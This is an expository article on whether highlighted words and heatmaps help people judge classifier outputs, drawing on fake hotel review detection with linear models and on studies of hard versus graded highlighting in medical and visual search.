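# Highlighted words and heatmaps as aids to human judgement

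## How a linear model's weights become highlighted words

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, praise or complaint, and genuine or fake reviews. In many such cases, a person makes the final decision, either because the law requires it or as a precaution. That person can see the program's answer, an explanation of what it is based on, or both. A common explanation for text is highlighting, which marks in colour the words that weighed most in the program's decision. Researchers call this a feature-based explanation, where a feature is any part of the input that the program takes into account (here, a word).

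Experiments are needed to test whether such highlighting helps people decide well, but the answer also depends partly on the program's arithmetic, only some of which appears on the screen. This arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which adds up one number per word. Researchers have studied these models closely on one task in particular, detecting fake hotel reviews.

### The reviews

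Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the first half of the dataset for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They commissioned the reviews so that there would be no doubt they were fake. They posted 400 jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small paid jobs, with twenty jobs for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels and a limit of one job per worker. The instructions asked workers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favourable fake customer review. Workers earned one dollar for an accepted review.

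For the genuine reviews, Ott and colleagues started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels and removed any that had fewer than five stars, were not in English or were shorter than 150 characters. They also removed 1,607 reviews by first-time authors, which they thought were more likely to contain spam. From the remaining 2,124 they drew 400 whose lengths followed the same distribution as the fakes, so that length would be little help in telling the two apart.

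These 800 reviews all praise their hotels. Ott, Cardie and Hancock added fake complaints, gathered in much the same way, in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013). The catalogue entry for the whole corpus, *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), lists 400 of these alongside 400 genuine negative reviews from six sites, including Expedia, Yelp and TripAdvisor. The corpus therefore contains 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews.

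The fake reviews are known to be fake, but the genuine ones are only presumed genuine. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020), which reports on later classifiers for the same corpus, does not treat the genuine half as a gold standard, though it describes that half's rate of deception as reasonably low. Some of the apparent errors that people and machines make on this task may therefore be correct judgements of mislabelled reviews.

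People are bad at telling deceptive reviews from truthful ones. Ott and colleagues first tried paid workers as judges, but some seemed to click at random, so they turned to three undergraduate volunteers, who each judged 160 of the positive reviews. The volunteers were right on 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of them. Guessing would get 50%, and only the best volunteer's score was better than that by a statistically significant margin. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive when half were. The volunteers also hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

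Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, reused the full set of 1,600 reviews to test how much a machine's help improves people's accuracy. The 80 paid workers who had no help labelled 20 reviews each, with 51.1% accuracy.

### The classifier and its score

A linear support vector machine does far better. Lai and Tan trained one on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the other 320 correctly. A second version of the model, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), reached 86.3%. Ott and colleagues had earlier reached 88.4% on the positive reviews, using single words as features.

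These figures come from this corpus and may not hold elsewhere. Lai and Tan also advise caution, and they note that anyone can copy a genuine review and post it under a false name. The deceptive review would then have exactly the same text as the genuine one, so no method that uses only the words could tell them apart.

The model reads each review as a bag of words, which means that it ignores word order entirely. For every word i in its vocabulary it records a number xᵢ, the count of that word in the review. (Some versions record only 1 for present and 0 for absent.) Training attaches to each word a weight wᵢ, and adds one further number b, the intercept, which is the same for all reviews. The score of a review is then

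s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, though only words that occur in the review contribute to it. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. What distinguishes a support vector machine from other linear models is how training picks the weights: it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with some allowance for reviews that fall on the wrong side. Once training is over, that history no longer matters, and the classifier is a list of words with a number beside each.

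The size of a weight gives the word's influence, and its sign gives the class the word favours. Which class is positive is a convention. In the tables of Ott and colleagues, positive weights indicate truthful reviews, but here they indicate deceptive ones. Ott and colleagues also scaled each review's counts to a vector of length one, so that long reviews do not get larger totals than short ones. This scaling multiplies every term of the sum by the same factor, so it cannot change the label when b = 0.

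Many of the words with the largest weights make sense after the fact. The best model of Ott and colleagues used word pairs and some psychological word categories as well as single words. Its strongest signs of a fake review included "chicago", "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband", and its strongest signs of a genuine one included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". They suggest that people who have stayed in a hotel mention its physical details, whereas people making up a stay have trouble inventing spatial detail and write about the circumstances, such as the trip and their companions. Lai and colleagues similarly suggest that someone imagining a visit names Chicago where a real guest would name particular places in the city. They also point out that this pattern would not hold for hotels elsewhere, since "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel could well be a specific point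 of comparison.

### From weights to marks

To turn this list into a display, Lai and Tan ranked the words in the review by |wᵢ|, the size of the weight without its sign, and coloured the top ten.

Lai and Tan tried two ways of colouring the words. In the uniform highlight, all ten words have the same colour and strength. In the heatmap, the words are in graded shades of blue, with the darkest for the largest weight. A scale beside the text runs from least to most important. Lai and Tan expected the heatmap to help more, based on an earlier experiment with graded shading in image search.

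Both displays are unsigned, meaning they show that a word has a large weight but not which class it favours. Lai and Tan left out the signs deliberately, because they wanted to see what people could do without the machine's answer, and coloured signs would have nearly revealed it. Lai and colleagues later tested a signed version, with words that favour "deceptive" in red, words that favour "genuine" in green, and darker shades for larger weights. One of their illustrations is a short, gushing review of a stay in Chicago that the machine correctly labels deceptive. The signed display shows seven words in red ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my", "will") and three in green ("on", "that", "very"). The unsigned display shows the same ten words in blue.

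In this smaller, invented example, the vocabulary has five words and b = 0. The directions of the weights follow the published models. The review reads, "My sister picked this Chicago place for its location. Very clean bathroom." Each of the five words occurs once. The table gives their weights and describes what each display would show.

| Word | Weight | Uniform highlight | Heatmap | Signed highlight |
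|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicago | +1.1 | blue | darkest blue | darkest red |
| location | −0.9 | blue | dark blue | dark green |
| my | +0.8 | blue | medium blue | medium red |
| bathroom | −0.5 | blue | light blue | light green |
| very | −0.3 | blue | palest blue | palest green |

The score is 1.1 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so the label is "deceptive", by a narrow margin.

Even with the signed display, the reader has to work out this label. A reader who counts colours finds three green words and two red, and concludes "genuine". To get the machine's answer, the reader would have to weigh the shades, 1.9 of red against 1.7 of green, and few people could do that by eye. The guess is easier for the Chicago review, which has seven red words and three green.

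### Why unsigned marks cannot fix the label

Reversing every sign in the example gives "chicago" −1.1, "location" +0.9, "my" −0.8, "bathroom" +0.5 and "very" +0.3. The score becomes −0.2 and the label changes to "genuine". Red and green swap in the signed display, but the unsigned displays don't change, because the ranking, the selection and the shades of blue depend only on |wᵢ|.

This holds for any linear model and any review. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the intercept changes s to −s but leaves every |wᵢ| the same, so two models that disagree about every review produce identical heatmaps. No rule that uses only the unsigned marks can give the right label for both models. Flipping the signs in the example individually gives 32 combinations for the five words, all with the same heatmap. Of these, 16 make the review deceptive and 16 make it genuine.

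Training on these reviews would never produce the reversed model, and a reader sees words rather than bare patches of blue. A reader who already knows that "my" is more common in the fake reviews can make good use of a mark on "my". The mark does not supply that knowledge, which might come from labelled examples the reader studied beforehand, written guidelines, or intuition about how liars write.

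Intuition may mislead readers here. Earlier research on deception had linked lying with fewer uses of "I" and "my", on the theory that liars distance themselves from what they say. Ott and colleagues found the opposite in their fake reviews, and they speculate that the writers were stressing their own presence to sound credible. A reader who trusted the earlier research would wrongly take a dark blue "my" as a sign of honesty.

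The machine's predicted label can also indicate direction, but only the sign of the total, not of each word. If the invented review were shown with the label "deceptive" and the unsigned heatmap, three of the five marked words would count against the label but look just like the two that count for it.

### What else the display leaves out

The sign is the largest loss, but restoring it would not put the whole calculation on the screen.

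Ten words are a small part of most reviews. The 400 positive fakes average about 116 words, and many words with small weights can add up. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the ten marked words sum to +0.4 and that forty others carry −0.02 each. The forty contribute −0.8, so the score is −0.4 and the machine's label is "genuine", although a reader who interpreted the signed marks perfectly would have concluded "deceptive".

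The intercept is not tied to any word, so it never appears in the displays. If b in the worked example were −0.3 instead of 0, the score would drop from +0.2 to −0.1 and the label would change, but every display would look the same.

A word adds wᵢxᵢ to the score, its weight times its count, but the display ranks and shades words by wᵢ alone. If "my" occurred three times in the example, it would contribute 2.4, more than twice as much as "chicago", but "chicago" would still have the darkest blue. A reader may compensate by noticing that "my" is highlighted three times and "chicago" only once. In a model that records only whether a word is present, however, the second and third "my" add nothing to the score, so the three highlights would overstate the word's contribution.

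A word's weight is the same in every review. "Chicago" gets its +1.1 whether it is part of a hotel's name or the subject of a complaint about the weather, and "very" gets its −0.3 in both "very clean" and "not very clean". The shading therefore shows a word's weight in the model, not how the word is used in the sentence. A neighbouring word can change what a word indicates. In the model by Ott and colleagues that included word pairs, "hotel" by itself was among the strongest signs of a fake review, while "the hotel" was among the strongest signs of a genuine one. Adding pairs to single words raised accuracy only from 88.4% to 89.6%, so single words classify reviews nearly as well on their own, but they are less adequate for explaining a particular review to a reader.

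The fixed list still has an advantage. Because the weights never change, what a person learns about "my" in one review stays true of the model in the next, and a patient reader could in principle memorize the words with the largest weights.

### Word scores from models that are not linear

Many current classifiers have no such list, because a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a separate procedure has to score each word. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a small linear model that approximates the complex one for texts close to the one being explained, and uses the linear model's coefficients as word scores. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) scores each word by its contribution to a particular prediction, averaged over the different orders in which one could add the words. Both methods give signed scores, and a word's score can differ from one review to the next.

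A transformer, a type of neural network, uses attention scores to set how much each word feeds into the processing of another. Lai and colleagues used these scores with BERT, a transformer that reached 90.9% on the hotel reviews. They averaged the 12 sets of attention scores in the network's last layer and highlighted the ten words with the highest averages. Attention scores lie between 0 and 1, so they have no plus or minus sign to separate red marks from green. A designer who wants both colours from such a model has to use a method like LIME, as Lai and colleagues did for comparison.

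Whatever produces the scores, the last steps are the same as before, and so is the consequence of leaving out the sign.

### Accuracy, agreement and overreliance

Experiments on these displays report up to three quantities, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of reviews that a person labels correctly. Agreement is how often the person gives the machine's answer. Lai and Tan compute it only where the machine's label is on the screen, and they call it "trust". That name is too strong, because agreement measures what people did rather than what they felt, and someone who ignores the label and flips a coin will still agree with it half the time. Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong.

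With two possible labels the three are tied together by simple algebra. Let m be the machine's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that a person follows, and o the share of its wrong answers that the person follows, which measures overreliance. Rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so

accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)(1 − o)

agreement = m·a + (1 − m)·o

With m = 0.87, as for the hotel reviews, a hypothetical reader who follows 90% of the machine's answers, whether right or wrong, has an agreement of 90% and an accuracy of 79.6%. A second hypothetical reader, who follows 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, has an agreement of 83.5% and an accuracy of 86.1%. Anyone who measured only agreement would see a display that moved people from the first pattern to the second as a failure, even though it improved their accuracy.

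The formulas also show how hard it is to improve on an accurate machine. Someone who follows its every answer scores 87% on this task without reading the reviews. The machine is right on about 278 of the 320 test reviews and wrong on about 42, so a reader who rejects more than about 15% of its right answers will score below 87% even after catching all its mistakes.

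## Three views of what highlighting does to a reader

In the most hopeful view, highlighting directs readers' attention but leaves the judgement to them. Lai and Tan's work supports this view. They wanted to make people more accurate on the hotel reviews while still letting them decide, even though a reader would have scored highest by copying the machine's answers. Some critics think that a marked word gives a reader too little to use. Others think that the marks push people towards an answer without teaching them anything about it.

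### Highlights guide attention

Lai and Tan begin with decisions that a society may not want to hand to a machine, however accurate it is. One example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court held that a COMPAS score should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that judges must know the tool's limitations. On fake news, Lai and Tan argue that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically. In such cases the machine can only assist, and the designer has to decide how much.

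They arrange the possible displays on a spectrum from full human agency, where a person sees only the review, to full automation, where the machine decides. Explanations without the machine's answer are next to the human end. These can be highlighted words, or two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. Showing the predicted label has more influence, and adding a statement that the machine is right about 87% of the time increases that influence. They think a label with a heatmap but no accuracy figure puts less pressure on the reader than a label with the figure. The ideal display improves people's accuracy with as little information from the machine as possible.

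Lai and Tan withheld the sign of the weights because a reader could otherwise count red and green words and answer without reading the review. The signed display would then work much like a predicted label, although it seems to belong near the human end of the spectrum. Unsigned marks only show where to look, so a reader can't determine the label from them alone. This is a defect if the marks are meant to explain the machine's answer, but an advantage if they are meant to keep it hidden.

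Lai and colleagues later took a milder position on signed highlights. Their version of the spectrum has six levels, with signed highlights between unsigned highlights and the predicted label. They describe signed highlights as relatively weak priming, a gentle push towards the machine's answer. They also say that the order of the levels approximates their intuition and that the distances between levels have no exact meaning. It is therefore still a matter of opinion how much red or green highlighting reduces the reader's part in the decision.

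A highlight that doesn't show which answer a word supports could still be useful, because a model may pick up on words that people overlook. Someone skimming a hotel review probably notices the praise and the complaints and passes over "my" and "location". If highlighting makes them stop at "my", they may see that the reviewer writes a lot about a husband and a holiday and almost nothing about the room. A reader who finds the highlights useless can ignore them, as Lai and Tan point out, and is then no worse off than without them.

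Lai and colleagues distinguish models that emulate human judgement from models that discover patterns, which shows where this hope is reasonable. In emulation tasks such as object recognition, people supply the correct answers, so a model can at best match them, and one that seems to do better has usually just learned the quirks of its dataset. In discovery tasks, the correct answers come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant released on bail commits a crime or whether a reviewer wrote honestly. Models for these tasks can find patterns nobody knew about and outperform people, as the classifier does on the hotel reviews.

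The use of an explanation depends on whether the model emulates people or discovers new patterns. People need little help to recognise a dog in a photograph, so explaining a model that emulates them mainly helps engineers find faults before they automate the task. Explaining a model that discovers patterns could teach people something new, or help them spot a pattern that will not hold elsewhere, such as a weight on the word "Chicago" when the model is applied to hotels in New York. Lai and colleagues treat the two cases as ends of a continuum, because a model that emulates experts may still teach a novice something new.

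The distinction also reveals a difficulty for the attention view. Readers can interpret a highlight most easily when they already know why the word matters, but then they hardly need the highlight. When a highlight reflects a pattern unfamiliar to readers, they lack the knowledge to make sense of it. Lai and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the connection between "Chicago" and deception is hard to grasp from a highlight alone.

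### A marked word gives no reason

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty as a general objection to highlighting in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They write that highlighting offers a "what" without a "why". The reader learns that a word mattered but has to guess the reason.

They think highlighting works well for tasks where the words themselves separate the classes. If a program decides that a film review is negative and marks "dreadful", readers need no further explanation. Genuine and fake reviews, however, use similar vocabulary and express similar feelings. The words that a model marks in them tend to reflect statistical correlations that readers don't recognise as reasons to believe or doubt a review.

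Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, to find out what readers do count as reasons. The interviewees thought aloud as they judged product reviews. They trusted short reviews in plain words, and reviews that mentioned flaws as well as merits. For example, a remark that a fabric was pleasant but slippery convinced one interviewee. They were suspicious of long, elaborate descriptions, repeated urging to buy, contradictions, and stories unrelated to the product.

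Most of these cues are not properties of single words. In one review from the study, the writer says the product was a Christmas present for a daughter and later says it was a birthday present for a son. A display could highlight every word of both sentences and the reader might still miss the contradiction between them. One sentence of prose is enough to point it out. A bag-of-words model cannot represent the contradiction because it only counts words.

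Naveed and colleagues therefore propose starting from how people already judge reviews. They turned the interviewees' cues into instructions for a language model, which classified each review and then explained the result. For each cue, the model had to describe what it found, how people tend to perceive it, and why it counted for or against the review. If cues conflicted, the model had to explain why one outweighed the other. Participants in a later survey preferred these explanations to highlighted words, though the survey measured opinions and not accuracy.

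Technical researchers usually judge an explanation by whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Naveed and colleagues base their proposal on the argument that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision, since an accurate explanation fails if nobody understands it. They also warn that a fluent explanation may persuade people even when little supports it, and they did not test whether their own explanations were faithful. They conclude that a good explanation should fit both the model's decision procedure and the evidence in the review.

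A more basic problem with building on people's existing cues is that the cues may be wrong. Unaided readers of the hotel reviews were right only about half the time. The interviewees distrusted elaborate detail, yet in the hotel reviews concrete detail about the room is a sign of a genuine guest. Product reviews may differ in this respect, but the interviewees knew that their cues could be wrong even there, and one had learned that fakes are not always long and polished. Lai and Tan also hoped to teach people patterns they didn't know, which an explanation limited to familiar cues cannot do. The proposal is therefore better suited to models that emulate human judgement than to models that discover patterns.

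A less drastic remedy is to keep the model's own words and add the missing reasons, which Lai and colleagues favour. In their interviews, all twelve people who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted as deceptive or genuine, and some made up reasons to help them remember the words. For "Chicago", the added reason might be that people who imagine a stay leave out specific places. The model has only a weight for the word, so somebody has to supply the theory. Lai and colleagues admit that this is hard to automate, and suggest asking readers to propose theories and test them on the model.

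### Highlights persuade without informing

The third view starts from the idea that people who get no reason may supply their own. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, separate two parts of an ordinary explanation. Causal attribution gives the chain of events that led to an action, and social attribution adds an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People attribute intentions very readily. In a 1944 experiment that Jacovi and Goldberg cite, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed animated shapes to viewers, who credited them with emotions and aims.

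A classifier's highlighted words come from a ranking of numbers, but a reader may see them as words that somebody chose in order to make a point. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the reader may treat the highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and sufficient to make it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. They suggest that people mainly see a heatmap as evidence, though not necessarily enough to settle the matter. Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader assumes one of these purposes and the method does not serve it.

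Most of their examples concern models with two parts, a selector that picks words from the text and a predictor that receives only those words. The highlight is faithful in the sense that the predictor used nothing else. But a reviewer might find a film about the history of Iran interesting and be disappointed only that it was so short. The selector may classify the review as negative because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, and then pass on only the word "disappointed". The reader concludes that the model misunderstood a harmless use of "disappointed", and cannot see that "Iran" was the real cause.

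Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the positions of the marks alone could reveal the model's decision, by training another classifier on the positions without the words. For one model of film reviews, this classifier predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A highlight can therefore carry information in a form that no reader would think to look for, although the result does not prove that the model's predictor relied on the positions.

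These failures don't carry over directly to a linear model, which has no selector that could hide anything, but its highlighting still doesn't match readers' assumptions. The display correctly shows the size of each weight, yet the two natural ways of understanding it are both mistaken. In the invented review of the Chicago hotel, a reader who treats the five marked words as evidence for the label "deceptive" is wrong about three of them, and the label played no part in choosing any of the five. Treating the marks as a summary is also a mistake, since they leave out much of what goes into the score.

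The mistake matters because people give justifications to win agreement. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a person who explains something may want to teach, to check their own understanding, to assign blame or to persuade, but someone who reads a machine's explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. They therefore object to making explanations "plausible" (convincing whether or not the model is right) for its own sake. They argue that when the model is wrong, a plausible explanation makes an innocent mistake look more like a lie.

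Here they disagree with Naveed and colleagues, who include persuasiveness among the six aims of their explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes social attribution as double-edged for a similar reason, because attending to what people expect can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. It also points out that evidence from a model has no meaning until somebody interprets it, which suggests that a clear caption could prevent some misunderstanding of a heatmap.

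A caption would not remove the effect of selection, because choosing which evidence to show is a form of argument, even if every word shown is in the text. Marking "Chicago" and "my" makes the invented review look fake, and marking "location" and "bathroom" makes it look genuine. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), programs pick sentences from a passage to get a question-answering model to choose an assigned answer. The model chose that answer more often with the selected sentences than with no evidence, and the sentences also worked on other models. A rule that marks the ten largest weights does not select words to support an assigned answer, but it too leaves most of the review unmarked.

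Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different procedure. The model first makes its decision from the full text, a selector then picks words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. In the invented review, "Chicago" (score +1.1) would pass and "location" (−0.9) would fail. Readers are right to take a highlight that passes as evidence for the decision. However, the procedure does not guarantee that the highlight shows all the evidence, and one that leaves out everything against the decision could still pass.

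### Where the views disagree

These views can be compatible, since highlights could guide attention in one task and mislead in another. Naveed and colleagues limit their objection to tasks where the classes share a vocabulary. But the views lead to different predictions on five questions that experiments can address.

- **Does shading help people look?** The attention view depends on it. The other two can accept that it does, since a reader may find the right word and still not know what to make of it.
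- **Can people use unsigned words without the machine's answer?** If accuracy rises, a marked word cannot be as useless as its critics claim. If it doesn't, there is little reason to withhold the sign.
- **When highlights raise agreement with a predicted label, does the content of the marks matter, or only their presence?** If highlights merely persuade, a random heatmap should work nearly as well as a real one.
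- **Do people catch the machine's errors?** Readers whose attention goes to the right words should sometimes notice that the words don't support the label. Readers who see the marks as a justification may follow wrong answers more often than they would without them.
- **Do people understand the marks as the designer meant them?** Someone who thinks that dark blue means "deceptive" will misuse even an accurate display, and may feel well informed while doing so.

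## Whether graded highlighting helps people search

Most research on whether marks help people search concerns pictures, and much of it is older than the experiments on hotel reviews. Radiologists look for tumours on X-rays, airport staff screen luggage, and analysts look for sports fields or missile silos in satellite photographs. A classifier can scan the picture first and mark the places where the target is most likely to be. It usually uses hard highlighting, which puts a box, circle or arrow on some places and leaves the rest unmarked. Soft highlighting shades each region by the classifier's confidence that the target is there. Lai and Tan expected the heatmap to help readers because of the soft highlighting experiments in Kneusel and Mozer's *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016).

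### What hard marks cost

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on medical images. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, studied one of the simplest marks, a circle on a chest X-ray. Half of their 40 images contained a simulated tumour, faint enough that readers would usually miss it. In the marked version of the set, every image had a circle, including those without a tumour, so the circle showed where a tumour would be if there was one, but not whether there was one. In that respect it resembles an unsigned highlight.

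Krupinski and colleagues asked five radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) to rate how sure they were that each image contained a tumour. The residents were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a higher rating to a random image with a tumour than to a random image without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The residents scored 0.502 when they had 15 seconds to search an unmarked X-ray. They scored 0.608 when two lines on a blank screen showed them where to look before the X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second, and 0.767 when the X-ray also had a circle on it.

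Knowing where to look was thus only part of the benefit. A second group of residents did hardly any better with two seconds than with a fifth of a second, so short viewing times don't explain the rest. Performance did improve, however, when Krupinski and colleagues blanked out the surroundings until only an area about the size of the circle remained. They concluded that the circle helps by keeping out the distracting anatomy around it. The circle also seems to make tumours outside it harder to detect, since the residents found those less well than tumours inside it. But this compares marked and unmarked places on the same kind of image, so it doesn't show by itself that readers would have done better with no circle.

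Kneusel and Mozer review studies that give clearer evidence that highlighting can harm search. Zheng and colleagues (2001) showed qualified radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) with marks of varying quality. Marks that caught 90% of the targets, with one false mark for every two images, made the radiologists more accurate. Poorer marks made them less accurate, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark.

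Drew and colleagues (2012) got a similar result outside medicine. Their participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background textured like a mammogram, with simulated marks on 75% of the Ts. Where the background hid the letters, the marks made participants better at finding marked Ts and worse at finding unmarked ones. Eye tracking confirmed that participants searched a smaller area when marks were present.

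People may be prone to early quitting, which means ending a search too soon, because thorough searching is hard. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked and can rarely check every item. They link early quitting to the relevance of a cue.

In daily practice the gains and losses may cancel out. Kneusel and Mozer cite a large study of practising radiologists by Lehman and colleagues (2016), in which computer-aided detection did not improve the accuracy of mammography on any measure. Newer systems can do better. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multicentre mammography study in which Gommers and colleagues tracked readers' eyes. With the system's support, readers spent longer on the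 lesions, looked at less of the breast overall, and were more accurate.

Matsumoto and colleagues found a different pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images twice, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues call this "find fast, verify thoroughly". However, the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have read more slowly partly because the task was new.

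One of the three radiologists also reacted very differently from the others when boxes were wrong or missing. On twelve images that had a lesion but no box, this radiologist was correct on eight in the session without boxes and two in the session with boxes, while the other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. On twelve clear X-rays with a false box, the same radiologist went from seven correct to two. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but an average across readers could hide one whom the boxes mislead badly.

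### Delaying the marks or disclosing their accuracy

Letting people search before they see any marks may keep the marks from narrowing their search. Zheng and colleagues (2004), as Kneusel and Mozer report, found that marks had little effect when they appeared after the radiologist's initial reading. When marks appeared together with the image, radiologists missed more unmarked targets and got worse at telling benign growths from malignant ones.

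A later paper on rare cancers, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), gives more support to delaying the marks. Participants who searched alone and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who had the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. But where the mark was correct, they missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw it immediately.

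Another remedy is to tell people how reliable the marks are, much as Lai and Tan told some readers the machine's accuracy. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) tested this with 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. The experiment varied the accuracy of the marks and whether participants knew it, and participants made worse decisions when they knew the accuracy. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't help anyone work out which marks are wrong.

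### Two reasons for shading

Soft highlighting marks a place more faintly when it is less likely to contain the target. Kneusel and Mozer give two reasons to expect this to work better than boxes.

Boxes all look alike, so people have to decide how far to trust boxes in general. If the boxes seem unreliable, people spend effort ignoring them, and if they seem reliable, people stop looking elsewhere. Graded shading lets people rely heavily on a dark region and only slightly on a pale one. This requires a well-calibrated classifier, meaning that about 70% of the places it rates at 70% contain the target.

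The second reason is that attention depends both on what stands out in a picture and on what the viewer is looking for. A tint makes a place stand out slightly more or less, and viewers can combine that with their own strategy. For instance, someone looking for a restaurant might follow the main roads and use a faint tint to decide which junction to check first.

Graded marks were not entirely new when Kneusel and Mozer studied them. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), the size of each prompt on a mammogram already varied with the likelihood of malignancy, although Kneusel and Mozer knew of no search software that displayed its uncertainty directly. They do mention systems that give a malignancy score when a radiologist asks about a particular spot, and report that such scores led to better decisions than ordinary marks. Their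 study added a direct comparison of graded and all-or-none marks, using classifiers of known quality.

### Searching for digits

Researchers measure how well a classifier separates targets from non-targets with d′ (read "d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. A classifier gives every item a confidence score, and the scores of targets and non-targets usually overlap. d′ is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in units of their spread. At d′ = 0, the two groups' scores coincide and can't be used to tell them apart. If the cut-off is set so that the error rate is the same for both groups, it misclassifies 36% of the items in each group at d′ = 0.75 and 6% at d′ = 3.07. Researchers can also calculate d′ for a person, from how often the person finds real targets and how often they report false ones. Saying "yes" more often does not by itself raise a person's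 d′.

In the first four experiments, paid online workers searched grids of handwritten digits for the digit 2. Kneusel and Mozer simulated a classifier by drawing a random confidence score for each digit, from one distribution for the 2s and from its mirror image for the others. The higher the score, the darker the digit appeared on its light blue background. By changing the distributions, they could simulate a classifier of any quality.

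The distributions they chose make it possible to calculate what information a threshold discards. For their weakest informative classifier (d′ = 0.75), a score of ρ is √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times as likely for a 2 as for another digit. That ratio is 3 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.6. In a grid of 100 digits with ten 2s, a digit with a score of 0.9 is a 2 about 25% of the time, and a digit with a score of 0.6 about 12% of the time. Hard highlighting with a threshold of 0.5 marks both digits the same way. It marks about 38 digits in total, of which six or seven are 2s. A threshold of 0.8 would mark about eleven digits, of which about three are 2s, and would leave about seven 2s unmarked.

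The same calculation shows that the scores are not literal probabilities, since a digit shaded at 0.9 is usually not a 2. But the shades put the digits in a useful order, which was enough to help people.

In Experiment 1, 25 people had 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s. Better classifiers led to faster searches throughout, and even the weakest informative one seemed to help. People took a median of 10.67 seconds to find eight targets with its shading, against 11.41 seconds with no shading. However, the time to find five targets did not reliably differ, and the authors admit that they searched the data for this comparison.

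Experiment 2 tested whether shading speeds up the search itself or only some fixed step, such as taking in the display. Each grid had a single 2 among 49 or 100 digits. Each additional digit added about 30 milliseconds to the search without shading, 21 with shading from a weak classifier, and 16 with shading from a stronger one. Only the stronger classifier's improvement over no shading was statistically reliable. Since the time per digit fell, the shading must have let people pass over some digits more quickly or skip them, as expected if it guides attention.

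Experiment 3 compared soft and hard highlighting for three weak classifiers. The hard version also used dark and light digits, without boxes, so the two displays differed only in whether the shading was graded. The 41 participants found more targets with soft highlighting. The differences were small to medium (0.22 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the classifier and time point), but this is the cleanest evidence in the series that grading itself helps.

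In all of these grids people knew how many targets there were, so they had no reason to give up early. In Experiment 4 they didn't know. Each grid contained zero, one or two targets (2s), and people pressed a button when they thought they had found them all. With better shading, they found targets faster and, in grids with two targets, missed fewer. They searched grids with no targets for just as long, so there was no sign that better shading made them quit early.

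Experiment 4 also included shading from a classifier with d′ = 0, which darkened digits at random. People appeared to do worse with this than with no shading, although the paper reports no separate test of the difference, and random shading had barely hurt performance in Experiment 1. Random shading is the visual-search equivalent of a random heatmap. People searching a grid of digits can discover that the shading is useless, because they can easily identify each darkened digit.

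### Searching satellite photographs

Digits are easy to recognise and neatly separated, unlike tumours and buildings, so Kneusel and Mozer used black-and-white satellite photographs of American towns for their last three experiments. Paid workers searched the photographs for McDonald's restaurants. A neural network rated how likely each patch of a photograph was to contain one. The soft version of the highlighting tinted the photograph red, more strongly where the network was more confident, and the hard version drew a red box wherever confidence reached 0.5. When tested on separate patches, the network recognised 88.6% of the restaurants and wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the other patches. But a photograph contains so many patches that a typical one still had six boxes.

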